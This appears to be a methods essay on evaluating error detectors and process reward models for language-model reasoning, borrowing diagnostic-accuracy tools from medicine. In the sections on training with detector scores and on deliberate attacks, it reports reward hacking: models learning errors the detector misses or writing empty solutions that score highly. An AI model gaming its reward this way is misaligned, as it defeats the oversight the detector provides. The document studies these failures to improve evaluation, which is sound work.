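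Treating repeated runs on one case as independent cases makes the confidence interval too narrow, and this mistake may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Averaging the accuracy of five runs estimates how well a *single* run performs. A majority vote of five runs is a different index test, with its own sensitivity and specificity. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, just to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between cases.

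Differences between prompts and settings don't average out in the same way. When Pandit and colleagues switched to asking for a verdict on every step, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got better at locating first errors, but Seed-OSS-36B's balanced F1 on that task fell from 45% to 34%. Raising gpt-oss-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its balanced F1 on steps from 60% to 71%, whereas a majority vote of up to 16 low-effort runs barely helped.

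A confidence interval for one prompt doesn't cover the differences between prompt wordings, so a team should also report how much the results vary across a few other reasonable wordings.

### Outputs that give no verdict

Critics sometimes refuse to answer, run out of space, reply "unsure" or produce text that software can't parse. Leaving these cases out can make a detector look much better than it is.

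Hard2Verify may have left some solutions out of its results for two PRMs. Pandit and colleagues had 100 solutions for testing PRMs, separate from those they used to choose thresholds. The percentages for the Qwen PRMs fit a test on all 100, but those for the two Skywork PRMs fit a test on only 90, perhaps because some solutions were too long for them. Skywork-PRM-7B's sensitivity for whole solutions is 96% if it flagged 70 of 73 flawed ones. If the nine missing flawed solutions counted as misses, it would be 85% (70 of 82).

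Medical researchers recommend a table with a third row. Here is one for an invented critic:

| | Error present | No error |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | 80 | 20 |
| **No verdict** | 10 | 30 |
| **No flag** | 10 | 350 |
| **Total** | 100 | 400 |

Its accuracy depends on what happens to the middle row:

| Treatment of "no verdict" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 88.9% | 94.6% |
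| Count as a flag | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Count as no flag | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Count as wrong in every case | 80.0% | 87.5% |

The last row is the *intention-to-diagnose* rule. A missing verdict counts as a miss if there is an error and as a false alarm if there isn't.

Schütz (2013), in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, applied this rule to 26 studies of CT scans for narrowed heart arteries, with 2,298 patients. Compared with leaving out unreadable scans, the rule lowered sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7% and the positive likelihood ratio from 9.1 to 4.4. The AUROC was 0.93 under the rule. Pavlou and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 for the other ways of handling unreadable results.

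Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) argue in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* that the intention-to-diagnose rule is too harsh. They simulated a test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity in which 10% of results were missing at random. Excluding the missing results gave estimates close to the true values, while the rule gave about 61% sensitivity and 79% specificity.

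Their objection holds if, among cases with the same true status, failures are unrelated to the verdict the test would have given. That is plausible when a network fault causes the failures, but doubtful when a critic runs out of space on long, difficult solutions, because it would probably judge those less accurately even if it had enough space.

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013) argue in *Diagnostic accuracy studies* that the main analysis should follow what will happen in practice. In their example, 15% of CT scans for bladder cancer were inconclusive. Leaving these out gave a PPV of 99%. But patients with an inconclusive scan would still need further examination, so these scans should count as positive, which reduces the PPV to 58%.

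An evaluation should count a detector's missing verdicts as flags if those traces will go to a reviewer, and as passes if they will go straight to the user. If the system will retry malformed outputs, the evaluation should use the same retry limit. The report can then give the intention-to-diagnose result beside the main one as a worst case, along with the number of missing verdicts among erroneous and clean cases. Medical studies often omit this information. Shinkins and colleagues found that only 35% of 1,156 studies adequately reported their inconclusive results.

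## Test whether acting on the detector helps, and where the medical comparison fails

A detector improves decisions only when a person or program acts on its flags. The net-benefit calculation leaves out this step by assuming that reading a flagged trace always reveals the error. But a reviewer may dismiss a correct flag, trust a wrong one or read the unflagged steps less carefully, so even an accurate detector can fail to improve the final decisions.

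### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. It did well in tests on selected cases. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without the software. In 31 of the cases, the original reader had judged the mammogram normal, but cancer was found later. The radiologists identified 42.1% of these cancers with CAD and 32.2% without it, but they also recalled more of the cancer-free cases with CAD (23.9%, compared with 16.9%).

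US regulators approved CAD in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Two large studies compared mammogram readings with and without CAD in ordinary practice. One followed seven clinics that adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, with about 85,000 mammograms before adoption and 31,000 after. The other covered digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about 130,000 read without CAD and 496,000 read with it.

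| | Seven clinics, before → after CAD | Later comparison, without → with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% → 84.0% | 87.3% → 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% → 87.2% | 91.4% → 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 → 4.20 | 4.1 → 4.1 |

Neither change in sensitivity was statistically significant. In the seven clinics, biopsies rose by 20% with no clear increase in the number of cancers found. Neither comparison was randomised, so unmeasured differences between the groups could be hiding a benefit. But 107 radiologists in the later comparison read mammograms both with and without CAD, and their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Because this is a subgroup result, it is weak evidence that CAD did harm, but it makes a large hidden benefit less likely.

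About a quarter of the test cases had cancer, compared with about five in 1,000 women at screening. In practice, radiologists had to dismiss nearly 2,000 false marks for every true one. There is also evidence that they were more likely to pass over a visible lesion if the software hadn't marked it. Reviewers of reasoning traces could easily get used to dismissing the detector's marks and passing over errors it hadn't marked.

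### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, a program acts on the detector's verdicts, so nobody can ignore them. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the detector's two kinds of mistake have very different effects. Accepting wrong solutions limits accuracy, as described earlier. If the detector's only mistake is rejecting right solutions, the system can keep sampling until one passes. When half the samples are right, a perfect detector needs five samples for at least a 95% chance of finding a right one. A detector that rejects every wrong solution but also half the right ones needs 11.

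Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that accepted wrong answers cap accuracy. They studied programs that must pass unit tests and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. On a problem the model can't solve, further attempts only give a wrong program more chances to pass, which does harm if a wrong answer is worse than none.

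Agrawal and colleagues' proof covers each kind of mistake with the other set to zero. Real detectors make both, and the ceiling is then the detector's NPV on the samples. When half the samples are right and sensitivity is 80%, the ceiling is 83% with perfect specificity and 71% with 50% specificity. Rejecting right solutions therefore lowers the ceiling, as well as requiring more samples, if the detector also accepts any wrong ones.

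Their practical advice mostly still holds. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ceiling of 82%. Adding ten points to sensitivity would raise the ceiling to 90%, while adding them to specificity would raise it to only 83%.

The proof also assumes fixed error rates and independent samples for a single problem, so putting averages into the NPV formula can mislead. Suppose the share of right solutions, *p*, is 90% on half the problems and 10% on the rest, with 80% sensitivity and perfect specificity. The average ceiling is 67%, but putting the average *p* of 50% into the formula gives 83%. Error rates also vary with the model. Stroebl and colleagues found that a model's accuracy was strongly correlated with how often its wrong programs passed the tests, and concluded that resampling can't bring a weak model up to the level of a sufficiently strong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*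 (2026) found the same correlation on three other sets of coding problems. It uses a pilot run to estimate how correlated errors are instead of assuming independence.

Correlation can raise or lower the ceiling. If a detector accepts every wrong solution to a fifth of the problems and none elsewhere, the average ceiling when *p* is one half is 90%, higher than under independence. On the affected problems, the ceiling is only 50%, however many samples the team draws.

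Most PRMs output scores, and choosing the highest-scoring solution from a larger pool works like raising the threshold. Accuracy can then exceed the maximum for a fixed threshold if most of the top-scoring solutions are correct, but it can also fall as the pool grows if a few wrong solutions score highest. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) relates the loss from imperfect selection to the verifier's ROC curve and to how well the generator's samples cover the good answers.

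Agrawal and colleagues used their argument to motivate PRISM, a training method that teaches a PRM to score a correct step above an incorrect one in the same position. PRISM raised a Qwen PRM's sensitivity on PRMBench from 30.7% to 52.9% but lowered its specificity from 95.4% to 87.3%. They report accuracy gains of up to 33% in best-of-N selection and up to 22% in guided search.

These experiments don't test the proof, because they used a different selection rule. The system added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. A wrong solution with a high score usually loses under this rule unless many other solutions reach the same answer.

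These results do show how poorly a benchmark score can predict benefit. On ProcessBench's OlympiadBench problems, PRISM located slightly more first errors than the original PRM (58.5% against 54.6%) but passed far fewer error-free solutions (72.6% against 85.5%). Its F1 was lower as a result (64.8% against 66.7%), so a team choosing by that score would have kept the original PRM.

### Training on the detector's scores

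Using detector scores as rewards changes the model that writes the traces, and so changes the population of errors. A common training objective adds up the rewards and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. Agrawal and colleagues note that the best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each step by a factor proportional to exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the step's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the detector scores a wrong step 0.9 and a right alternative 0.6, training multiplies the odds of the wrong step against the right one by e³, or about 20.

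An invented example shows what this can do to a detector's sensitivity. Before training, 1,000 traces contain 190 errors of a kind that the detector catches 90% of the time and ten of a kind that it never catches. Training removes most of the first kind and makes the second ten times as common:

| | Errors before | Caught before | Errors after | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind the detector usually catches | 190 | 171 | 20 | 18 |
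| Kind it never catches | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 171 | 120 | 18 |

Errors have fallen by 40%, but the detector's sensitivity has also fallen, from 86% to 15%, even though the detector itself hasn't changed. The number of caught errors has therefore dropped by 89%, and a team that watched only the flags would think training had almost solved the problem.

Training can also produce output that no test set contained. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, some models trained only on PRM scores learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that the PRM scored highly. With the paper's own PRM, which needs no human labels, the problem appeared much later, but the model eventually wrote only a single step. An empty solution contains no wrong step, so even a perfect detector of wrong steps would not flag it.

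A team should therefore track true accuracy alongside the reward throughout training. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tracks both for a small model trained on competition problems using scores from either of two PRMs. If the reward rises but accuracy doesn't, the model is probably exploiting the PRM's mistakes.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each version of their PRM. The model scored 42.5% on GSM8K with PRISM and 31.2% with the original PRM. On AMC competition problems, it scored 9.6% with PRISM and 3.6% with the original, but these percentages are consistent with 8 and 3 correct answers out of 83. It did slightly worse with PRISM on two other benchmarks. The published results suggest that PRISM is the better reward, but they don't show that either PRM helped, because they include neither the model's scores before training nor a training run without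 a PRM.

The same pressure exists without retraining. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that a team that tries many prompts and keeps the one a judge model scores highest is also selecting for whatever the judge misses. They cite a study in which a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points as measured by one judge and by 13.1 points as measured by a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

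### Helping human reviewers

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for people checking long reasoning traces. It splits a trace into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one relies on. It then checks factual claims against web searches and uses a logic solver to test whether conclusions follow. Diagrams show the flagged steps and the later steps that depend on them.

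Its detector is designed to favour sensitivity, and flags a claim if the search finds no evidence for or against it. On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, it averaged 80.1% sensitivity and a PPV of 30.6%. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt averaged 65.8% sensitivity and a PPV of 43.2%.

Across all the traces, 44% of false alarms had spread from an earlier flag. In one trace, the model correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (a triangular number is a sum 1 + 2 + … + *n*). The fact-checker found a related but different claim, treated it as a refutation and marked the statement as false. That misjudgement led to 18 flagged steps in a row.

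A step-level PPV counts the burst as 18 false alarms. A reviewer who can trace the burst to its source might dismiss all 18 with one check, while someone working through a plain list might investigate each step separately. The work false alarms create therefore depends on the interface as well as the detector, and only a study of people using both can measure it.

Chen and colleagues recruited 16 participants aged 18 to 31 from a university, with backgrounds from finance to ocean engineering. Most used reasoning models almost daily. In sessions of about 50 minutes, they used ReasonDiag to examine a flawed mathematics solution and a flawed answer about baseball statistics. On a seven-point scale, they rated ReasonDiag 6.25 on average for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the solution was correct. They rated the display of how errors spread 5.44, and some found its dense links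 hard to read. Participants could diagnose factual errors immediately from the evidence shown, but subtle logical errors still took time and sometimes specialist knowledge.

These ratings show that people liked the tool, but not that it made them more accurate or faster. No group did the same tasks with plain text, and the published results are ratings and comments, not scores for correct diagnoses. The cases included no sound solutions, so the study also couldn't show whether false alarms lead people to reject good work. That risk is serious, because in a mammography experiment cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

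### Where the medical comparison fails

Medical methods work best when the test and the disease stay much the same between the study and later use. A detector can change suddenly if its supplier updates the underlying model, even under the same product name. Small changes to its instructions also affect its results. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of AI systems that write medical notes, in which a new instruction raised the judge's confirmation rate for suspected errors from 9.3% to 79.0%.

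The traces also change, and training can make them change in response to the detector. A model rewarded by a detector can learn to make the errors that the detector tends to miss, whereas tumours don't adapt to what a radiologist tends to miss. Accuracy measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy afterwards.

Researchers can also generate as many traces as they like, which they can't do with patients. This makes some experiments much easier, because they can run the same problem through a system with and without the detector. They can also search thousands of traces for ones the detector misclassifies, but the results of such a search don't estimate how often it fails in ordinary use.

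Diagnostic accuracy studies are still useful, but these problems limit how long and how widely their results apply. A sensible response is to treat each new model, prompt or threshold as a new index test and repeat the evaluation. Medical regulators already face this problem with software. The FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan that describes planned changes and how they will be tested. Under its guidance, manufacturers should keep the test data separate. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that a sealed test set stops being independent once its results guide revisions, so a team that updates its detector often will need new cases.

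They recommend rescoring a fixed set of labelled cases and having experts review fresh ones between evaluations. If the detector's verdicts on the fixed cases change, the detector has changed. If they stay the same but experts disagree with the detector more often on fresh cases, the traces have probably changed. The fresh sample must include both flagged and unflagged traces.

They also suggest cumulative-sum charts, which add up departures from the expected rate over time. Suppose experts check 50 random traces a week and normally disagree with the detector on five. Eight disagreements in one week would be unremarkable, since there is about a 12% chance of seeing at least that many. Four such weeks in a row would total 32 disagreements instead of the expected 20, which would rarely happen by chance.

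Deliberate attacks need separate tests. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks don't directly examine how a fixed PRM behaves when someone builds traces to raise its score. Its experiments alter traces in ways that have a verified effect on correctness, then measure whether the altered traces score higher. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and a team that plans to train on the scores should take it seriously even if the error almost never occurs naturally. A failed search is weaker evidence of robustness, since a different search might succeed. The team should report both kinds of result separately from sensitivity and specificity.

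### A trial with and without the detector

To measure benefit, a team has to compare results with and without the detector. The right comparison depends on the use:

| Use | What to compare | Main outcome | Harms and costs to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an answer | Detector-based choice and majority vote, at equal computing cost | Share of problems with a right answer and sound reasoning | Right answers discarded, delay |
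| Training | Several runs with the detector's scores and several without | Error rate on sealed problems | Empty, very short or evasive solutions |
| Human review | Reviewers with and without flags | Share of flawed solutions released | Sound solutions rejected, time spent |

The comparison group determines what a trial can establish. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using detection software with two readers. This design can test whether the software can replace a second reader, but not whether a single reader finds more cancers with the software than without it.

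For automatic selection, a team can run both methods on every problem and use the paired analysis described earlier. Measuring the detector's effect on training requires repeated training runs, because two models trained with the same rewards can differ by chance, and testing one of them on more questions won't reveal that variation.

In a trial of human review, the team could draw solutions from ordinary work and randomly decide which ones will carry flags. Each reviewer handles both kinds but never sees the same solution twice. Reviewers decide whether to release, correct or reject each solution, and the software records how long they take. Experts who don't know which solutions carried flags then judge the released and rejected work. The team analyses every solution in its assigned group, even if the reviewer ignored the flags, because ignored flags are part of how the detector performs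 in use. For a tool like ReasonDiag, a third group of solutions could carry the same flags in plain text, which would separate the value of the diagrams from that of the detector.

Such trials can be large. If reviewers working alone release 30% of flawed solutions, and the team hopes the detector will reduce this to 20%, the trial needs about 290 flawed solutions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means about 1,450 solutions per group if 20% are flawed and 14,500 if 2% are, before allowing for differences between reviewers. A study with high power to detect CAD's effect on sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms, according to an estimate in the study of the seven mammography clinics.

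The amount of testing should depend on what could go wrong. Abou Mrad and colleagues consider a blinded comparison on stored cases, followed by a monitored rollout, enough for a narrow, low-risk change that is easy to reverse. For broad, high-risk changes, they want a prospective trial in the real workflow. They also want teams to decide beforehand what results would make them withdraw the change, and to withdraw it if clinical performance falls short, even if the judge's scores improve.

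## Appraise a published evaluation and report your own

A team choosing a detector usually starts with someone else's evaluation. The team needs to know what the researchers did and whether that supports the claim it cares about. Medical researchers use a reporting checklist to see what a study did, and a risk-of-bias tool to judge whether it supports the claim.

### Complete reporting and sound design

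STARD 2015, the checklist by Bossuyt and colleagues, lists 30 items that a report of a diagnostic accuracy study should include. Among them are how the researchers found their cases, whether they fixed the threshold in advance, a diagram of how many cases dropped out at each stage, and a table of test results against the reference standard. A paper can include all 30 and still describe a bad study. Researchers who report that they chose a threshold on their test cases have met the item on thresholds, but their accuracy figures are probably still too high.

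An extension for AI, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues), was published in September 2025. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2021), which announced the project, pointed out that papers used the word "validation" in different senses and relied on unfamiliar measures such as the F-score. Readers of detector papers face both problems. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for dental radiologists, STARD-AI puts extra emphasis on data sources, annotation and processing, tests on outside data, and fairness.

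With the risk-of-bias tool QUADAS-2 (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2011), a reviewer assesses a study in four domains: patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing (who got which test, when, and who dropped out). The reviewer judges the risk of bias in each domain, which is the risk that the study gives a wrong answer to its own question. In the first three, the reviewer also judges applicability, which is whether the study's question matches the reviewer's. A flawless study of error detection in grade-school arithmetic has a low risk of bias, but it would be a poor guide to a detector's accuracy on legal reasoning.

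The original QUADAS, from 2003, had 14 questions, which mixed these judgements with others about how fully authors had described their methods. In *Updating QUADAS*, the steering group proposed separating bias from applicability and dropping the questions about reporting. It also kept the rule against a total score, which would let a careful reference standard make up for a poor choice of cases. Experienced reviewers can still confuse risk-of-bias tools with reporting guidelines. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* corrects its own first submission, which had described a reporting guideline as a risk-of-bias tool.

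Decent evidence supports the domains. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent effects on accuracy from case-control designs, the reference standard, partial and differential verification, and the prevalence and severity of the disease. The effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity, but even a small bias in specificity can badly distort a detector's PPV when errors are rare.

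A newer version, *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. Reviewers now start by describing the ideal study for their question, then judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole study. The domains are now participants, index test, target condition and analysis. Reviewers also make an overall judgement. *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein*, an early application of the tool, gives the rule that the overall risk is high if it is high in any domain, and low only if it is low in all of them.

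Reviewers appraising a claim that one detector beats another also need to ask about the comparison itself, for example, whether both detectors were tested on the same cases. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that an extension called QUADAS-C provides these questions, and that current guidance recommends using it alongside QUADAS-3.

### Whether checklists improve reporting

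The journal *Radiology* made reporting checklists mandatory in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use…*, scored 39 of the journal's diagnostic accuracy studies from 2015 and 27 from 2019 on 29 of the STARD items. The median score rose from 18.0 to 19.5. The share of studies with a flow diagram rose from 38% to 96%, but the share that cross-tabulated test results against the reference standard, the item readers need most, rose only from 5% to 11%. In 2019, 11% of studies justified their sample size and 22% explained how they handled indeterminate results.

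Some of that improvement would probably have happened without the mandate. *European Radiology* endorsed STARD but didn't require it, yet over the same years the share of its studies with flow diagrams rose from 21% to 50%, and the share with cross-tabulations from 10% to 19%, according to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*. Flow diagrams increased much more at *Radiology*, which suggests that the mandate had some effect.

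Gentler measures have done worse in randomised trials, though these involved other kinds of medical study. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, had journals email reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported items. Published reports of clinical trials covered 69.3% of these items with the email and 66.6% without it. For trial protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

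Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates…*, gave some authors a writing template with the checklist items built in and gave others only a recommendation to use the right checklist. Manuscripts from the template group reported 57% of items completely, compared with 50% in the other group. Only 37 of the 130 authors who joined the trial sent in a manuscript, so the interval for the difference runs from −5 to +18 points, and a template might help a good deal or not at all. An earlier trial found a benefit from a similar writing aid, but its participants were students in an organised writing session. Nobody has yet shown that the template later in this section would make detector papers more complete.

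### Judging a claim about ProcessBench

The appraisal below uses the four domains of QUADAS-2 to examine whether a high ProcessBench score shows that a detector is ready to screen a current model's reasoning. It compares ProcessBench with an ideal study, which would take a random sample of that model's traces from ordinary work, run the detector exactly as the team will use it, have experts label every trace without seeing the detector's verdicts, and include every trace in the analysis.

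Patient selection has a high risk of bias because Zheng and colleagues sampled solutions by whether the final answer was right. This is milder than comparing severe cases with healthy volunteers, since both groups came from the same problems and models. But the sampling determines what share of flawed solutions have a right answer, which is 23% in ProcessBench and 47% for the better model in the earlier answer-key example. A detector that catches 90% of flawed solutions with wrong answers and 60% of those with right answers would have 83% sensitivity on ProcessBench and 76% on the better model's traces.

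Concern about applicability is also high, because the solutions cover only competition and school mathematics and come from 12 open models from 2024 or earlier, eight of them in the Qwen family.

The index test has a lower risk of bias. Zheng and colleagues chose the Skywork thresholds on GSM8K, only one of the four problem sets, and before training their own PRM they removed training examples that shared problems with ProcessBench, so the risk of bias in their results is low outside GSM8K. The risk is unclear for a detector advertised today, because the labels are public and its developers could have used them to choose a prompt, a threshold or training data.

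Applicability depends on how the team will run the detector. Zheng and colleagues report the open critics' results from a majority vote over eight runs, so a team that plans to run such a critic once would be using a different index test. A monitor that reads raw traces also wouldn't get the evenly divided steps that ProcessBench provides.

The labels come from agreement between experts rather than from any detector's output, so the risk of bias from the reference standard is low for GSM8K. The risk is unclear for Omni-MATH because the experts disagreed so often. Applicability is a concern because the target condition is the location of the first error. A team that only wants to know which solutions to read would count a flag on the wrong step as a success, so the score is too low for that team. But the labels also count errors that the model later corrected, which the team might not care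 about.

Flow and timing has a high risk of bias, because the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions after experts had read them.

Two domains are at high risk, so the overall risk is high and the claim fails whatever the score. The detector may still be good, and its score isn't necessarily too high, since some of these faults lower the score. A high score is still a good reason to test the detector on local traces, but if it scored low on the easy problems, it makes sense to try another detector first.

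### Three benchmarks compared

QUADAS-2 has no domain for the base rate, calibration or statistical uncertainty. A team that wants to screen traces needs all three, so the next table adds them. Each benchmark is judged as evidence about screening a current model's everyday reasoning, which is a harsher test than it was designed for.

| | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | MedPRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
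| Case selection | Partial: natural errors, but older models and a fixed share of right answers | Partial: natural errors from frontier models of 2025, but only competition problems | Weak: planted errors, though in matched pairs |
| Threshold | Good on three of the four problem sets | Good: separate solutions for tuning and testing | Good: 0.5, fixed beforehand |
| Reference standard | Good on easy problems, doubtful on the hardest | Good: experts and three rounds of review, but no independent second labels | Partial: physicians reviewed machine-made edits |
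| Flow | Weak: about 30% discarded, though openly reported | Partial: 40 of 240 solutions removed before labelling | Good: every flawed chain has its clean original |
| Base rate | Artificial: 65% of solutions | Very high: 79% of solutions | Artificial: 50% of chains |
| Calibration | Not measured, but others have used the labels to measure it | Not measured | Doubtful: a cut-off of 0.5 suits only calibrated scores |
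| Uncertainty | No intervals, but 1,179 clean solutions are enough for narrow ones | No intervals for the main results, and only 42 clean solutions | Thousands of pairs, but each pair counts as one unit |

None of these benchmarks was designed as a deployment study, and each has a strength the others lack. Zheng and colleagues provide by far the largest set of natural errors with expert labels, and they acknowledge that some labels may be wrong. Pandit and colleagues avoided planted errors so that their cases would resemble those verifiers encounter in frontier mathematics. For a team that checks competition-level proofs, the concern about applicability is much smaller than the table suggests. MedPRMBench covers dangerous errors that are too rare to collect, and its creators checked it for wording that gives the planted errors away.

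### A one-page report

The following report is for an invented study of the earlier claim about Detector D and Model M's physics solutions. The flow diagram shows what happened to every solution:

```
Model M's physics solutions, 1 March to 11 April     19,250
  |   Excluded: 850 repeat solutions to the same problem
  v
Eligible solutions                                   18,400
  |   Not sampled: 17,000
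  v
Random sample, read by Detector D and by experts      1,400
  |   Excluded: 30 that the experts could not decide
  v
Analysed                                              1,370
  |-- Flagged        366  ->  248 flawed,  118 sound
  |-- No verdict      31  ->    9 flawed,   22 sound
  |-- Not flagged    973  ->   13 flawed,  960 sound
```

"Flawed" means that the solution ends with an unresolved error. The rest of the report fits in a table, with 95% intervals in brackets:

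| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | D flags at least 90% of flawed solutions and at most 15% of sound ones |
| Role | First filter: staff read only the solutions that D flags or fails to judge |
| Detector | Version 2.3, one run per solution, no access to answers |
| Threshold | Stated probability of error of 10% or more, chosen on 600 solutions from January |
| Reference standard | Two physicists per solution, who did not see D's verdicts, and a third for disagreements |
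| Agreement | The first two physicists agreed on 1,232 of 1,400 solutions (88%) |
| Planned size | About 240 flawed and 1,050 sound solutions, for an 80% chance of confirming each limit if the true rates are 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity |
| Base rate | 270/1,370 = 19.7% (17.7% to 21.9%) |
| Sensitivity | 257/270 = 95.2% (91.9% to 97.2%) |
| Specificity | 960/1,100 = 87.3% (85.2% to 89.1%) |
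| PPV | 257/397 = 64.7% (59.9% to 69.3%) |
| NPV | 960/973 = 98.7% (97.7% to 99.2%) |
| No verdict | 31 solutions, counted as flags because staff will read them. Counting them all as wrong lowers sensitivity to 91.9% and leaves specificity unchanged |
| Calibration | Average stated probabilities of 2%, 19% and 95% in three groups. Actual shares: 13/973 (1%), 17/120 (14%) and 231/246 (94%) |
| Undecided cases | D flagged 17 of the 30. If all 30 went against D, sensitivity would be 90.8% and specificity 85.9% |
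| Not tested | Whether staff correct the errors they are shown, other subjects, later versions of Model M |
| Data | A public file with D's verdict and every expert label for each solution |

The study supports the claim because neither interval extends below its minimum, but the margin is narrow. If all 30 undecided solutions were counted against D, both estimates would still meet their minimums, but both intervals would extend below them. Readers could not have learned this from a report that began with the 1,370 analysed solutions.

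Because the report gives the counts, readers can estimate the PPV at their own error rate. If their model leaves an unresolved error in 5% of solutions, they can put the two rates into Bayes' rule and expect a PPV of about 28%, provided the cases are otherwise similar.

### The cost of these standards

A researcher might reasonably object that all this takes too much work for a field that moves so fast. The physicists in the invented study made 2,968 readings, including third opinions on 168 solutions. At 20 minutes each, the readings would take nearly 1,000 hours, about twice the labour behind Hard2Verify. The team might well have replaced Model M before the study ended.

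AI researchers in medicine face the same difficulty. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues, 2026) found 27 reporting guidelines for AI in healthcare from 2020 to 2025. The paper says STARD-AI's limitations include its length, which may discourage people from using it, and the risk that new technology will make it outdated.

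Most of the expense, though, comes from collecting and labelling cases, and reporting adds very little. Anyone who has calculated an F1 score already has the counts for a two-by-two table. Only three of the 27 *Radiology* studies from 2019 included one, even under a mandate, so cost can't be the main obstacle to reporting.

A team can also reuse its labels when the detector changes. The physics team can run next month's version of D on the same 1,370 solutions and pay only for the computing, as long as nobody has used those solutions for tuning. A new Model M would need new labels, but the team could keep its instructions, software and trained labellers.

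The objection is much stronger against demanding a full study of every new idea. Early research asks whether a method works at all, and an existing benchmark is often good enough for that. The requirements should therefore depend on what the authors claim:

| | Early research | Deployment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Accuracy on a named benchmark | Minimum accuracy for a named model, task and role |
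| Cases | An existing benchmark, with any planted errors reported separately | A random sample of traces from the intended use |
| Detector | Published version, prompt and inputs, with a threshold from other data | The same, frozen before the study starts |
| Labels | The benchmark's own | At least two experts per trace, blind to the verdicts |
| Results | Two-by-two counts, missing verdicts and a file of individual verdicts | The same, with a flow diagram |
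| Base rate | PPV at a few plausible rates | Measured in the intended use |
| Calibration | Only if the authors treat scores as probabilities | On local traces, if anyone will act on the probabilities |
| Uncertainty | Intervals that resample whole problems | The same, with a sample size set in advance |
| Benefit | No claim | A trial with and without the detector, if the team claims better decisions |
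| Expiry | Date and model versions | A new evaluation when the model, prompt or threshold changes |

The early-research column requires no new labels, and most of it should take a day or two of work. Meeting only those requirements is enough to support a claim that a detector finds more first errors on ProcessBench than earlier detectors. A claim that the detector is ready to monitor a working system needs the evidence in the other column.

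Judging by Speich and colleagues' trials, reminding reviewers about such a list probably won't achieve much. Benchmark maintainers could do more by listing a score only if the authors upload a verdict for every case. The maintainers' software could then calculate the counts, the intervals and the PPV at several base rates, so authors would have nothing extra to write.
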